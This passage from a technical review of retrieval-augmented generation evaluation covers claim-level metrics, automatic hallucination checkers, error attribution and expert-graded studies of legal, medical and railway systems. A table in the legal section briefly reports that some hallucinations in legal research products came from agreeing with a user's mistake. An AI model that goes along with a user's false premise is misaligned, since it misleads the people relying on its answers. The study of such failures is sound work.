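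The result may not hold for manuals, even if it holds for these collections. The torque tables in revisions 3 and 4 are nearly the same distance from the technician's question, so a distance measure would show almost no loss if one were retrieved instead of the other. Averages can hide such cases. Dimitropoulos and Mamoulis cite earlier research in which vector search systems with similar average recall produced noticeably different answers, because some did very badly on a minority of hard questions.

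### Why the studies disagree

The four main studies compare retrieval with answers, but differ in what they score, what they compare and what they count as success.

| Study | What the retrieval score counts | What it compares | Measure of success | Link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| El Kassimi and colleagues | Words shared with a reference text | Settings of one system | Correct option chosen | Hardly any |
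| Trappolini and colleagues | Usable passages, less distractors | Sets of passages for the same question | Correct, abstained or wrong | Moderate |
| Samuel and colleagues | Facts the response needs | Requests, and averages of 15 retriever set-ups | Share of facts included | Strong to weak, depending on the system |
| Dimitropoulos and Mamoulis | Nearest embeddings | Levels of simulated loss | Similarity to a reference, or a grade | Hardly any |

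The scores that worked best were those closest to the content of the answer. *Evaluating RAG Metrics in Applied Contexts* (2026) also supports this. It compared automatic metrics with people's ratings of answers and found a correlation of nearly 0.7 for claim recall, the metric from Ru and colleagues that checks whether the retrieved passages support each claim in the reference answer. According to the paper, the relevance of the passages alone probably doesn't explain such a high correlation. Question difficulty might contribute, since a question with a simple, clearly stated answer is easier both to find passages for and to answer.

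Averages also make the link look stronger than it is for any single question. For individual NeuCLIR requests, α-nDCG explained between 7% and 31% of the variation in coverage (the squared correlation), depending on the system. The 8.5% that recall explained in *Recall Is Not Enough* is within that range. Averaging over many questions removes much of the noise, so a retrieval score can be useful for choosing a retriever even if it is a poor guide to whether a particular answer is correct.

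Retrieval scores limit how many answers can be correct but don't guarantee a minimum. A model that has never seen the firm's manuals can give the right torque only if the retrieved text contains it, apart from lucky guesses. If the right table reaches the prompt for 90% of torque questions, the system can answer at most about 90% correctly. It may answer fewer correctly, because the model can misread the table or use a distractor instead. Raising the 90% to 95% raises that maximum by five points, but the share of correct answers may not change, as happened with the DeepSeek model on the radio questions.

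## Checking answers and tracing errors to their cause

Retrieval scores do not show which answers are wrong, so operators also have to check the answers. They then need to find the stage that caused each error, because a better language model will not restore a torque table that the indexing software split in two.

### Claims, faithfulness and correctness

One answer can contain both true and false statements, so checkers usually split it into claims, short statements that they can judge one at a time. They compare each claim with the retrieved passages to measure faithfulness, and with an expert's reference answer to measure correctness. Ru and colleagues use these formulas, in which precision and recall describe the answer, not the retriever:

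- Faithfulness = answer claims that the passages support / all answer claims
- Precision = answer claims that the reference answer supports / all answer claims
- Recall = reference claims that the answer contains / all reference claims
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the pump system answers: "The flange bolts on model B have an M12 thread. Tighten them to 65 N·m. This value does not apply to stainless steel bolts. Check the torque again after 24 hours." The retriever returned clause 7.2 of revision 3, which differs from revision 4 only in the torque value. No passage includes the instruction to check the torque again.

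| Claim | Do the passages support it? | Does the reference answer support it? |
|---|---|---|
| The thread is M12 | Yes | Yes |
| The torque is 65 N·m | Yes, in revision 3 | No, it gives 85 N·m |
| Stainless steel bolts are an exception | Yes | Yes |
| Check again after 24 hours | No | No |

Faithfulness is 3/4 and precision is 2/4. The reference answer also has four claims: the M12 thread, 85 N·m, the exception, and a pointer to clause 7.3 for lubricated threads. The system's answer contains two of them, so recall is 2/4 and F1 is 0.5.

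The 65 N·m claim passes the faithfulness check, and only comparison with the reference answer shows that it is wrong. If the system deleted the unsupported 24-hour claim, faithfulness would rise to 1, but the torque would still be wrong. A live system has no reference answer, so it can usually check only faithfulness. The formulas also give a wrong torque no more weight than a missing thread size.

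### What the claims reveal about the model

Ru and colleagues also sort the claims by origin. They define hallucination as the share of answer claims that neither the passages nor the reference answer supports, which is 1/4 here. Noise sensitivity is the share that a passage supports but the reference answer does not, also 1/4. Self-knowledge is the share that only the reference answer supports, which is zero. Context utilization is the share of reference claims found in the passages that also appear in the answer. The passages contain three reference claims, all but the 85 N·m claim, and the answer includes two of them, so utilization is 2/3.

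Noise sensitivity is meant to describe the model, but in this example the model read the page correctly and the retriever supplied the wrong edition. An operator who saw only the score might replace the model when the fault was in the retriever.

Ru and colleagues applied these metrics to eight systems, using 4,162 questions from ten subject areas. Faithfulness was between 88% and 96%, but precision was only 52% to 62%. Much of the gap came from claims that the passages supported but the reference answers did not. Some of those claims were probably harmless, because the method counts a true statement as incorrect if the reference answer leaves it out. Utilization was also low, at 55% to 61%, so the models omitted much of the needed information that the retriever had found.

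### What automatic checkers miss

*RAGCHECKER* uses a language model, Llama 3 70B, both to extract the claims and to check them. *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compares three other approaches: prompting a model for a verdict, measuring a model's uncertainty, and reading its internal activity. Entailment models, which developers train to decide whether one text follows from another, are a further option. Each has likely blind spots in a pump manual:

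| Checker | How it works | What it may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Model judge | A language model reads the claim and the evidence and gives a verdict | One changed digit in an otherwise accurate sentence |
| Entailment model | A trained classifier labels the claim as supported or not | A claim that depends on two passages, or on a unit in a distant heading |
| Uncertainty measure | Software checks, for example, whether repeated answers agree | A wrong figure that the model reads from the same page every time |
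| Internal signals | A classifier looks for patterns in the model's activity as it answers | A faithful answer from an outdated page; it also needs access that many commercial services do not give |

Wrong numbers are easy to miss when the conclusion is right. *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (Leung, Belbahri and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question about which of two companies reduced its liabilities more. The system named the right company but gave the reduction as $50 million instead of $30 million, because it had added two unrelated figures. A judge that compared only the conclusions would accept this answer.

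Units and conditions need the same care. "85 foot-pounds" has the same number as the correct 85 N·m but equals about 115 N·m. Splitting an answer into claims can also remove a condition: "85 N·m, except for stainless steel bolts" might become "flange bolts need 85 N·m", which is too broad. The pump firm could add a simple program that checks whether each number and its unit appear in the cited passage. It would catch an invented 58 N·m, but not the 65 N·m from revision 3, because that value does appear in the passage cited.

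Scoring rules can also let errors through. *RAG-TESTER* (Maiztegui, Ayerdi and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4.1 Nano to rate answers on faithfulness, relevance, completeness, clarity and keywords, with 1 point for "true", 0.5 for "partially" and 0 for "false". An answer passes if it averages at least 0.5 and its faithfulness is not "false". A relevant, clear and partly faithful answer could therefore pass with 0 for completeness and keywords.

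The judge failed 21,633 of 72,000 answers. To check its verdicts, the team had four larger models vote on a sample of 382 failed answers, taken from these tests and a comparison run. This can identify answers the judge wrongly failed, but not wrong answers it passed.

Researchers often test hallucination detectors on RAGTruth, a set of answers in which people marked the errors. According to *Leveraging Low-Level Symbolic Competences for Unsupervised Grounding in Hallucination Detection* (2026), RAGTruth draws on web-search questions, Yelp business data and news articles, and its errors are defined relative to the retrieved document. A high score on RAGTruth is therefore weak evidence that a detector can catch errors involving torque tables or outdated editions.

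Detectors also miss errors in general text. In *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), the step that selected answers for repair missed 203 answers that people had marked as containing hallucinations. Automatic judges then measured the remaining errors, but they agreed poorly with each other, so the apparent benefit of the repairs depended on the judge.

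### Do the metrics agree with people?

In July 2026, *Evaluating RAG Metrics in Applied Contexts* compared metrics from four software libraries with human ratings of answers about a company's own documents. Quentin Brabant, of the telecom company Orange, used 479 French documents on subjects such as service offers and customer relations. Employees wrote 96 questions, including 15 with no answer in the documents. The system retrieved passages using BM25 and embeddings, then gave the top five to GPT-3.5, now an old model. Two evaluators rated each answer from 1 to 5, and their ratings correlated at 0.85.

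The answer metrics from Ru and colleagues, especially recall, agreed best with the ratings. METEOR, an older measure based on matching words, did surprisingly well. The faithfulness and hallucination metrics agreed only weakly, which Brabant expected because they do not use the reference answer. They are therefore a poor substitute for checking correctness, but they may still measure faithfulness well, since the ratings combined factual accuracy with relevance.

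The experiment also shows why a retriever should get credit only for finding the right text. The share of reference words it retrieved correlated with the ratings at 0.35, but the correlation was 0.05 when Brabant counted any passage from the right document as a success.

Most of these correlations are imprecise because the experiment used only 96 questions. Brabant sees a larger problem in its use of a single system. A metric that measured only question difficulty would correlate with the ratings but give every system the same score. He therefore recommends testing metrics on at least two systems.

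Ru and colleagues had already compared their metric with human judgement by showing people pairs of answers to the same question from different systems and asking which was better. Over 280 pairs, the metric had a correlation of 0.62 with people's overall preferences, compared with 0.48 for the best rival metric and 0.70 between two annotators. For correctness alone, its correlation was 0.50, compared with 0.64 between annotators. The metric can therefore help to compare systems, but it is a weaker guide to which answer is factually right.

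### Replacing one part at a time

A checker can find a wrong answer without identifying its cause. To find the cause, an operator can change one part of the system and ask the question again. Suppose an expert has identified the right passage for the flange bolt question:

1. **Supply the right passage alone.** If the answer becomes correct, the model can read the table, so the fault lies in the search or in the other passages. If it stays wrong, the operator can try clean text from the original file. A correct answer then points to damage during text extraction or splitting.
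2. **Add the right passage to the ones originally retrieved.** If the answer is wrong again, a distractor such as the revision 3 table is probably responsible.
3. **Remove the right passage.** The model should now abstain. If it still answers "85 N·m", it may be using memory or another passage, so its success in the first test does not prove that it read the table.
4. **Keep the passages fixed and change the model.** If a stronger model answers correctly, the first model was the weak point. If several models give the same wrong answer, the passage, the question or the reference answer may be at fault.

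A model can give different answers to the same prompt, so the operator should repeat each test several times. Chen and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 on BrowseComp-Plus by giving it all the evidence pages directly.

Ru and colleagues tested eight systems, combining two retrievers with four models, so their results show the effect of changing either part. The table gives the F1 score for the answers as a percentage.

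| Model | BM25 | E5-Mistral (dense retrieval) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 50.3 | 52.7 |
| Llama 3 70B | 46.3 | 50.2 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 42.9 | 45.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 42.1 | 45.0 |

Changing the retriever raised the share of reference claims found in the retrieved passages from 74.0% to 83.5%, but raised F1 by only 2.4 to 3.9 points. Replacing Llama 3 8B with GPT-4 raised F1 by about eight points with either retriever. These models date from 2023 and 2024, and the size of each gain depends on the alternatives tested, so the table does not show that the language model is generally the weaker part of the system.

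Repairing an answer is another way to test a diagnosis. *Doctor-RAG* (Jiao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses a small model trained to name the type of error in a failed run and the step where it began, then reruns only the affected part. It repaired 22.1% of runs where the small model's diagnosis matched a stronger model's, and 10.5% of runs where it did not.

The misdiagnosed runs may simply have been harder. To test this, the team repaired 587 of them again, once with the wrong label and once with the stronger model's. Using the stronger model's label raised the success rate only from 17.2% to 19.8%. Many of the wrong labels came from confusing two kinds of search error that needed similar repairs, so correcting them often changed little.

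### Published lists of failures

*Seven Failure Points When Engineering a Retrieval Augmented Generation System* (Barnett, Kurniawan and colleagues, 2024) gives a widely applicable list of failure points drawn from three systems: a tool for reviewing research papers, a tutor for university students and a biomedical question-answering system. The pump examples are invented.

| Failure point | Pump example |
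|---|---|
| Missing content | Nobody has indexed revision 4, but the system answers anyway |
| Missed the top-ranked documents | The right table ranks eighth and the system keeps five passages |
| Not in context | The retriever finds the table, but the system drops it to shorten the prompt |
| Not extracted | The model receives the table but takes the figure for the cover bolts |
| Wrong format | The technician asks for a table and gets a paragraph |
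| Incorrect specificity | The answer explains torque in general without giving the value |
| Incomplete | The answer gives 85 N·m but omits the exception for stainless steel |

Barnett and colleagues do not count how often each failure occurred. For the biomedical system, they found that an automatic checker was stricter than human reviewers, but the reviewers were not biomedical experts and may have missed errors.

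Leung and colleagues extend the list to 16 types of error: three in splitting, three in retrieval, two in reranking and eight in generation. They warn that these overlap, because an early error often causes a later one. In one example, the question was which of two defendants received the longer sentence. The retriever found passages giving both sentences, but the reranker put the one with the eight-year sentence below the cut-off. The model then named the defendant who got four years, although its answer also noted that the other sentence was missing. This is a reranking error, but the model should also have abstained.

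### Why the failure counts differ

Three teams have counted the causes of errors in systems that can search more than once. Aghajani Asl, Asgari-Bidhendi and Minaei-Bidgoli (2025), in *FAIR-RAG*, used a language model and human experts to classify 200 errors from four question sets. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Graph Topology Meets Energy-Driven Pathfinding*, classified 200 errors on HotpotQA by hand. Jiao and colleagues used the model Qwen3.5-Plus to label 3,131 failed runs from three systems.

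| Cause | Aghajani Asl and colleagues | Li and colleagues | Jiao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval missed the evidence | 32.5% | 74.5% | 52.2% |
| Faulty search queries or handling of queries | 12.0%, including filtering | No separate category | 22.4% |
| Faulty check of the evidence | 24.5% | No separate category | No separate category |
| Model misused the evidence | 31.0% | 21.0% | 13.4% |
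| Other | None | 4.5%, evidence lost while selecting text | 12.0%, right answer in the wrong form |

Sampling error cannot explain the gap between 32.5% and 74.5%. With 200 errors in each sample, the 95% confidence intervals are about 26% to 39% and 68% to 80%.

Differences in how the papers define retrieval errors explain much more. In *FAIR-RAG*, Aghajani Asl and colleagues' system checks whether it has enough evidence and searches again if not. If the check stops the search too early, they count this as an error of the check, not of retrieval. Li and colleagues' system has a similar check but no category for its mistakes, so a search that stopped too early would probably count as a retrieval failure. Adding the query and evidence-check errors in *FAIR-RAG* to its retrieval errors gives 69.0%. This is an upper limit on the share that Li and colleagues would count as retrieval failures,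 because some of the added errors involved misreading evidence that the system had found.

The same regrouping brings Jiao and colleagues' figure close to Li's. They count a retriever error when a sensible query misses the evidence, and a search error when faulty reasoning produces a bad query. Together these make up 74.6% of their failed runs. The two types are hard to tell apart. The small diagnostic model's labels matched Qwen3.5-Plus's on only 62.0% of the search errors.

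The causes of errors also depend on the questions and the collection. In *FAIR-RAG*, retrieval caused 47% of the errors on TriviaQA, which asks for obscure single facts, while faulty evidence checks caused 28% to 32% on the question sets that need several steps. *FAIR-RAG* traces the retrieval failures mainly to information missing from the collection, a problem that requires more documents. Li and colleagues included all the supporting passages in their collection, so their retriever had missed evidence that was there and needed a better search. Leung and colleagues leave faults in the collection out of their list.

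Teams also disagree about what counts as an error. Jiao and colleagues required an exact match with the reference answer, so about one in eight of the answers they counted as failures was correct but worded differently. Maiztegui and colleagues counted a true statement about the respiratory system's functions as a failure because the document under test did not contain it.

When a run contains several faults, Jiao and colleagues assign the error to the earliest one. This tends to increase retrieval's share, because retrieval happens before the model answers. Suppose the pump system gives 100 wrong answers, and the right table was missing from the prompt in 70 of them. The rule attributes 70 errors to retrieval and 30 to the model. But supplying the missing tables might correct only 45 of those 70 answers, because the model misreads the table in the other 25. The model would then have a fault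 in 55 cases, the original 30 plus these 25.

All three counts come from general-knowledge questions, and none has a category for damaged text or the wrong edition. If the retriever returns revision 3 instead of revision 4 because a revision label is missing, the error would probably count as a retrieval failure in all three. The pump firm would need to record such errors separately, because a better ranking model would not supply the missing label.

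## Expert evaluations in law, medicine and engineering

Researchers in law, medicine and railway engineering had specialists grade the answers in their own fields. Anyone can check most general-knowledge answers with a search engine, but non-specialists may not notice a misstated rule of law or an unsafe dose.

### Three legal research products in 2024

Magesh and colleagues tested LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI and two Thomson Reuters products: Westlaw AI-Assisted Research, which searches cases and statutes, and Ask Practical Law AI, which searches only practice guides. They registered their 202 questions with an outside body before running the tests from March to May 2024, which kept them from picking questions they already knew the products would get wrong.

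| Type of question | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| General legal research | 80 | Bar exam questions |
| Specific to a place or time | 70 | Must employers in the Sixth Circuit accommodate a disability that makes commuting difficult? |
| False premise | 22 | Which case shows that a pedestrian can steal sunlight from a solar panel? |
| Factual recall | 30 | Who wrote the majority opinion in a named case? |

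Team members with legal expertise graded every answer by hand. They called an answer accurate if it was correct and its sources supported it, and incomplete if the product declined to answer or gave no source for its key statements. They classed the rest, which contained a false statement or misused a source, as hallucinated. Another grader agreed with the original grade on 85.4% of a sample of 48 answers (kappa 0.77).

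| Product | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% |

GPT-4 answered the same questions without retrieval and hallucinated more often than any of the products, but it was prompted not to hedge "unless absolutely necessary", which probably discouraged it from abstaining. Incomplete answers also accounted for part of the products' lead. With those answers excluded, the hallucination rate is about 21% for Lexis+ AI and roughly 45% for each Thomson Reuters product. When the Thomson Reuters products did respond, they were not significantly more reliable than GPT-4.

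Westlaw's answers were also the longest, at 350 words on average compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI, so they had more chances to contain at least one error. Magesh and colleagues deliberately chose hard questions and do not present these rates as estimates for everyday use.

### Why the legal products failed

Often no single document answers a legal question, because judges develop the law case by case. A passage may closely match the question but not apply, because it comes from another jurisdiction, an overruled case or a rule with special conditions. Choosing what to search for can also require legal reasoning.

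One bar exam question asked whether a court should grant an airline's motion to dismiss a lawsuit over a fatal plane crash. Ask Practical Law AI retrieved material on motions to dismiss in bankruptcy and patent cases. This material matched the question's wording, but the answer depended on negligence law, which the question did not name. A lawyer would have identified that issue before searching.

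The products list the documents they retrieve, but not the exact text that the model receives. Magesh and colleagues used these lists to infer the likely cause or causes of each hallucination.

| Contributing cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Practical Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search missed the best sources | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| Source did not apply | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| Faulty reasoning | 28% | 61% | 49% |
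| Agreement with a user's mistake | 6% | 0% | 3% |

These are shares of each product's hallucinations, and Westlaw had about twice as many as Lexis+ AI. Poor search contributed to hallucinations in about 8% of all Lexis+ AI answers and 7% of all Westlaw answers, while faulty reasoning contributed to them in about 5% and 20%. The gap therefore came mostly from how the model used its sources. One Westlaw answer included the claim that a court had recognised players' ownership of digital content in the game *Second Life*, but the cited passage only described an announcement by the game's maker, the defendant.

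Westlaw also sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the product adds citations after writing the answer and leaves out any case that Westlaw has flagged as bad law. If so, the statements most likely to be wrong would have no citation for a lawyer to check.

### The vendors' objections

The first version of the study did not include Westlaw AI-Assisted Research. LawSites, a legal technology news site, reported criticism that the researchers had compared LexisNexis's general research tool with a narrower Thomson Reuters product, Ask Practical Law AI. Thomson Reuters objected that this product was not intended for researching primary law. A law firm's knowledge officer tested the Westlaw tool on one of the published failures, a question about why Justice Ginsburg dissented in a case where she had not. The tool corrected the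 mistake.

Daniel Ho, one of the researchers, replied that Thomson Reuters had refused three requests for access to the Westlaw tool. The company then granted access, and the team added the results on 30 May 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial*. The critics were right that the choice of product mattered, because the Westlaw tool gave accurate answers twice as often as Ask Practical Law AI but also hallucinated about twice as often.

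LexisNexis's chief product officer, Jeffrey Pfeifer, told LawSites that the company's own analysis showed a much lower hallucination rate, and that the researchers had defined hallucination more broadly than the company did. He also said that an upgrade in late April 2024, after the tests, had addressed many of the problems. LexisNexis promises "hallucination-free linked legal citations", meaning that each link leads to a real document, so the promise is compatible with the Stanford result.

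### Later tests of legal tools

LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) cautions that the Stanford study predates LexisNexis's Protégé, released in January 2025, and Westlaw's CoCounsel, released in August 2025. Independent testing has been incomplete. LexisNexis withdrew from a February 2025 comparison by the testing organisation Vals AI, and told Artificial Lawyer that a product upgrade had made the analysis out of date (*Vals Publishes Results of First Legal AI Benchmark Study*, 2025).

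In October 2025, Vals AI published a test of legal research that did not include LexisNexis or Thomson Reuters. *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (LawSites, 2025) reports that three smaller legal products scored 79% to 81% for accuracy on 210 questions, compared with 80% for ChatGPT and 71% for lawyers working without AI. The legal products' main advantage over ChatGPT was the quality of their sources, for which they averaged 76% and ChatGPT scored 70%. Lawyers still did better on about a third of the question types, and the AI systems scored 11 points lower on questions that covered several states.

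The two largest vendors did much worse on a test that contained only such questions. In *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026) asked 1,647 yes-or-no questions about state unemployment insurance law, such as whether a state can deduct food-stamp debts from unemployment benefits. They took the correct answers from tables that US Department of Labor lawyers compile over about six months. Here, precision is the share of "yes" answers that were right, and recall is the share of true "yes" cases that the system found.

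| System | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Westlaw AI | 58% | 50% | 91% |
| Lexis+ AI, with Protégé | 64% | 69% | 29% |
| Best standard system from an earlier study | 66% | 57% | 81% |
| STARA, a research tool | 83% | 76% | 87% |

Westlaw answered "yes" too readily. On the food-stamp question, it cited laws that allow states to deduct child support, a kind of distractor that also causes errors in other systems. It accepted only 300 characters of input, so the team had to cut the background that the other systems received. Lexis+ AI missed most of the relevant laws, and its answers depended on how many states it searched at once. When the team asked about three states instead of all 50, half of 24 answers changed and accuracy rose from 66% to 83%.

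STARA keeps the structure of each state's code and attaches definitions, cross-references and parent provisions to every section, so its result supports preserving structure during indexing. But some of the researchers who evaluated STARA also developed it. They found that the government lawyers had missed many laws. Of STARA's 181 apparently false "yes" answers, 135 were right, and counting them as correct raised its accuracy to 92%. The researchers checked only a sample of the commercial products' apparently false "yes" answers. Three of eight from Lexis+ AI and five of 47 from Westlaw were right, so the published gap between STARA and these products is probably somewhat too large.

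A newer language model can reduce errors but does not eliminate them. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) tested eight systems on 317 questions about the EU's data protection regulation and a French-language civil code. Between 8.3% and 48.3% of answers contained at least one unsupported or contradicted claim. GPT-5 with BM25 had the lowest rate on the civil code, 8.3%, and tied for the lowest on the EU regulation, 20.1%. With a dense retriever, GPT-5 had a higher rate than the older GPT-4 on both texts (36.2% compared with 20.1% on the EU regulation), though its answers were also longer.

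Das and colleagues also report a stricter measure that counts only contradicted claims. It should never exceed the looser measure, but for GPT-5 with BM25 on the civil code it is 16.6%, twice the looser figure. The two measures must therefore differ in some other way, perhaps in the text used to check each claim.

They found high hallucination rates on questions with false premises, whereas the products Magesh and colleagues tested did best on those questions. Grading may explain part of the difference. For these questions only, Magesh and colleagues gave credit when a product declined to answer and reported that it had found no relevant sources.

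Errors from the large vendors' products still reach the courts. beSpacific's *“Hallucinations” by West and Lexis AI?* describes an April 2026 decision in which a US appeals court found errors in a brief prepared with CoCounsel. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) reports that in October 2026 another federal court reviewed filings whose author admitted copying legal claims from a Westlaw AI tool without checking them. A public defender interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) said that both vendors' tools cite real cases that do not support the point, a problem the Stanford team also described.

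Such cases cannot show how often the tools fail, because nobody counts the filings without errors. The later tests do not repeat the Stanford questions on the current products, so they do not establish whether the 17% and 33% rates have fallen.

### Medical questions with and without retrieval

*Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B with and without retrieval on 100 real questions from patients and 100 in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Each model answered every question both ways, producing 800 answers. Eighteen medical experts made 80,502 judgments about the passages, citations and answers.

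The retriever, MedCPT, specialises in biomedical text. It searched research articles, textbooks, clinical guidelines and Wikipedia, and returned 16 passages per question. Each question came with a list of must-have statements that a good answer should include, and a passage counted as relevant if it at least partly supported one of them. Only 22% of the passages were relevant, and 31% of the questions had no relevant passage. Together, the 16 passages supported 33% of the must-have statements. Results were worse for the exam questions, whose long case histories may have made relevant passages harder to find.

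The models also chose poorly among the passages. 41% of the retrieved passages that GPT-4o cited were relevant, and it cited 49% of the relevant passages available. Llama's figures were 43% and 28%. Llama also drew 38% of its references from memory, and the team could not find 77% of those online.

Retrieval made both models' answers slightly worse on every measure:

| Change with retrieval, in percentage points | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B |
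|---|---|---|
| Answers with no factual error | −6.0 | −1.0 |
| Statements that were true | −1.6 | −1.9 |
| Answers with every must-have statement | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Must-have statements included | −0.4 | −5.4 |

The differences are small. The six-point drop for GPT-4o amounts to 12 of its 200 answers, and the experts agreed only moderately about which statements were true (Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa, was 0.51). The same expert graded all four answers to a question, so a strict or lenient grader would have affected each version alike. The results are better evidence that retrieval failed to help than that it did serious harm.

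The effect on completeness depended on how the evidence was handled. The table shows the share of must-have statements each model included without and with retrieval.

| Passage supporting the statement | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieved and cited | 68.2% → 71.7% | 50.5% → 56.9% |
| Retrieved but not cited | 65.3% → 60.6% | 57.2% → 56.0% |
| Not retrieved | 64.2% → 62.1% | 51.3% → 44.8% |

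When the retriever missed the evidence, the models left out facts that they had included when answering from memory. Part of the gain in the first row is automatic, because a model that cites a passage has usually also used its content.

Some errors came from retrieved passages that did not fit the question. GPT-4o correctly judged a prolactin level of 28 ng/mL to be normal without retrieval, but with retrieval it called the level abnormal because a passage gave an upper limit of 25, which did not apply to the case. When asked whether poison ivy is contagious, Llama received passages about the comic-book character Poison Ivy and described her instead.

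Kim and colleagues then trained a filter on the experts' labels to remove irrelevant passages, and had the system search again using the model's first answer as the query. On MedMCQA, a set of multiple-choice questions, Llama scored 52.8% without retrieval, 62.0% with 32 unfiltered passages and at most 64.8% with both remedies, so most of the gain came from retrieval alone.

The remedies helped more on another question set, MedQA. With 16 passages, ordinary retrieval scored 66.0%, slightly below Llama's 67.2% without retrieval, while the combined method scored 76.2%. GPT-4o gained 3.4 and 6.6 points on the two hardest of five question sets but did not improve significantly on the other three. The experts did not grade these answers, so the gains measure only how often the models chose the right option, not whether they could explain it factually.

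The expert evaluation used only one retriever. The team tried BM25 and a newer embedding model on the multiple-choice questions, where no retriever was consistently best. A better retriever might still have changed the results of the expert evaluation.

### Railway specifications

*Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Support Railways Engineering Tasks* (Russo, Bombini and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that an Italian engineering company built with the University of Bologna. It answers questions about three specifications for the European train control system, one of which is 701 pages long. Confidentiality agreements required the company to run everything on its own computers, so it used small models with at most 7 billion parameters. The software discarded all images.

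Five employees who represented typical users tested three releases. They rated each answer from 1 to 4, consulting the specifications when in doubt. For some questions, they could also compare the answer with one that experienced colleagues had written.

| Release | Main changes | Rated 1 | Rated 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | None | 44% | 23% | 2.2 |
| Second | BM25 added to the embedding search; new prompt | 30% | 39% | 2.69 |
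| Third | Tables indexed separately with a caption and summary; new model | 15% | 62% | 3.21 |

The paper reports the first average as 1.25, but its breakdown of the ratings gives about 2.2. The second release therefore improved the average by about half a point, not the reported 1.44. Each release changed several things at once, so the ratings do not show whether the third improved because of the new treatment of tables or the new model, Gemma 3 4B.

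Even in the third release, about one answer in seven received the lowest rating. The testers traced these failures mainly to questions that required inference from passages far apart in the document. Very long tables remained difficult, and the system could not answer questions about diagrams. In the first release, it also tended to invent the meaning of an acronym when the search returned poor passages. Rephrasing the question did not always help.

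### Why retrieval helped in law and hurt in medicine

The three evaluations measured different things:

| | Law | Medicine | Railways |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | GPT-4 without retrieval | The same models without retrieval | Earlier releases only |
| Who judged | The research team, with legal expertise | 18 medical experts | Five intended users |
| What counted as an error | A false statement or an unsupportive citation | A false statement; omissions counted separately | A low rating |

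The medical comparison best isolates the effect of retrieval because only the retrieved text changed. The legal products differ from GPT-4 in other ways, such as LexisNexis's citation-checking software. The railway study cannot show whether retrieval helped because it did not include a test of the same model and questions without retrieved passages. Russo and colleagues explain that privacy rules prevented a comparison with commercial systems, but they could still have run this test on their own model.

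The evaluations probably disagree partly because they treated citations differently. GPT-4 had to recall case citations from memory, and a single bad one was enough for a correct answer to count as a hallucination. Retrieval had an obvious advantage because a search of a legal database supplies real cases. The medical experts' factuality scores did not penalise a bad reference if the statement beside it was true. The legal products could also avoid a hallucination by declining to answer, as Ask Practical Law AI often did.

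How much the model retains from training probably matters too. GPT-4o answered 92.2% of the MedQA questions correctly without retrieval, which left little room for improvement and many chances for an irrelevant passage to mislead it. Its recall of the radio regulations was much weaker, and retrieval helped there. Neither the legal nor the medical study varied how familiar the material was, so this explanation is an inference from separate studies.

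Better search might be another reason for the legal products' advantage. Retrieval improved the medical answers when the system found the right passage and the model used it, but the search usually found too little. The legal vendors do not disclose exactly which text their models receive, so Magesh and colleagues could not calculate a figure comparable to the 22% in medicine.
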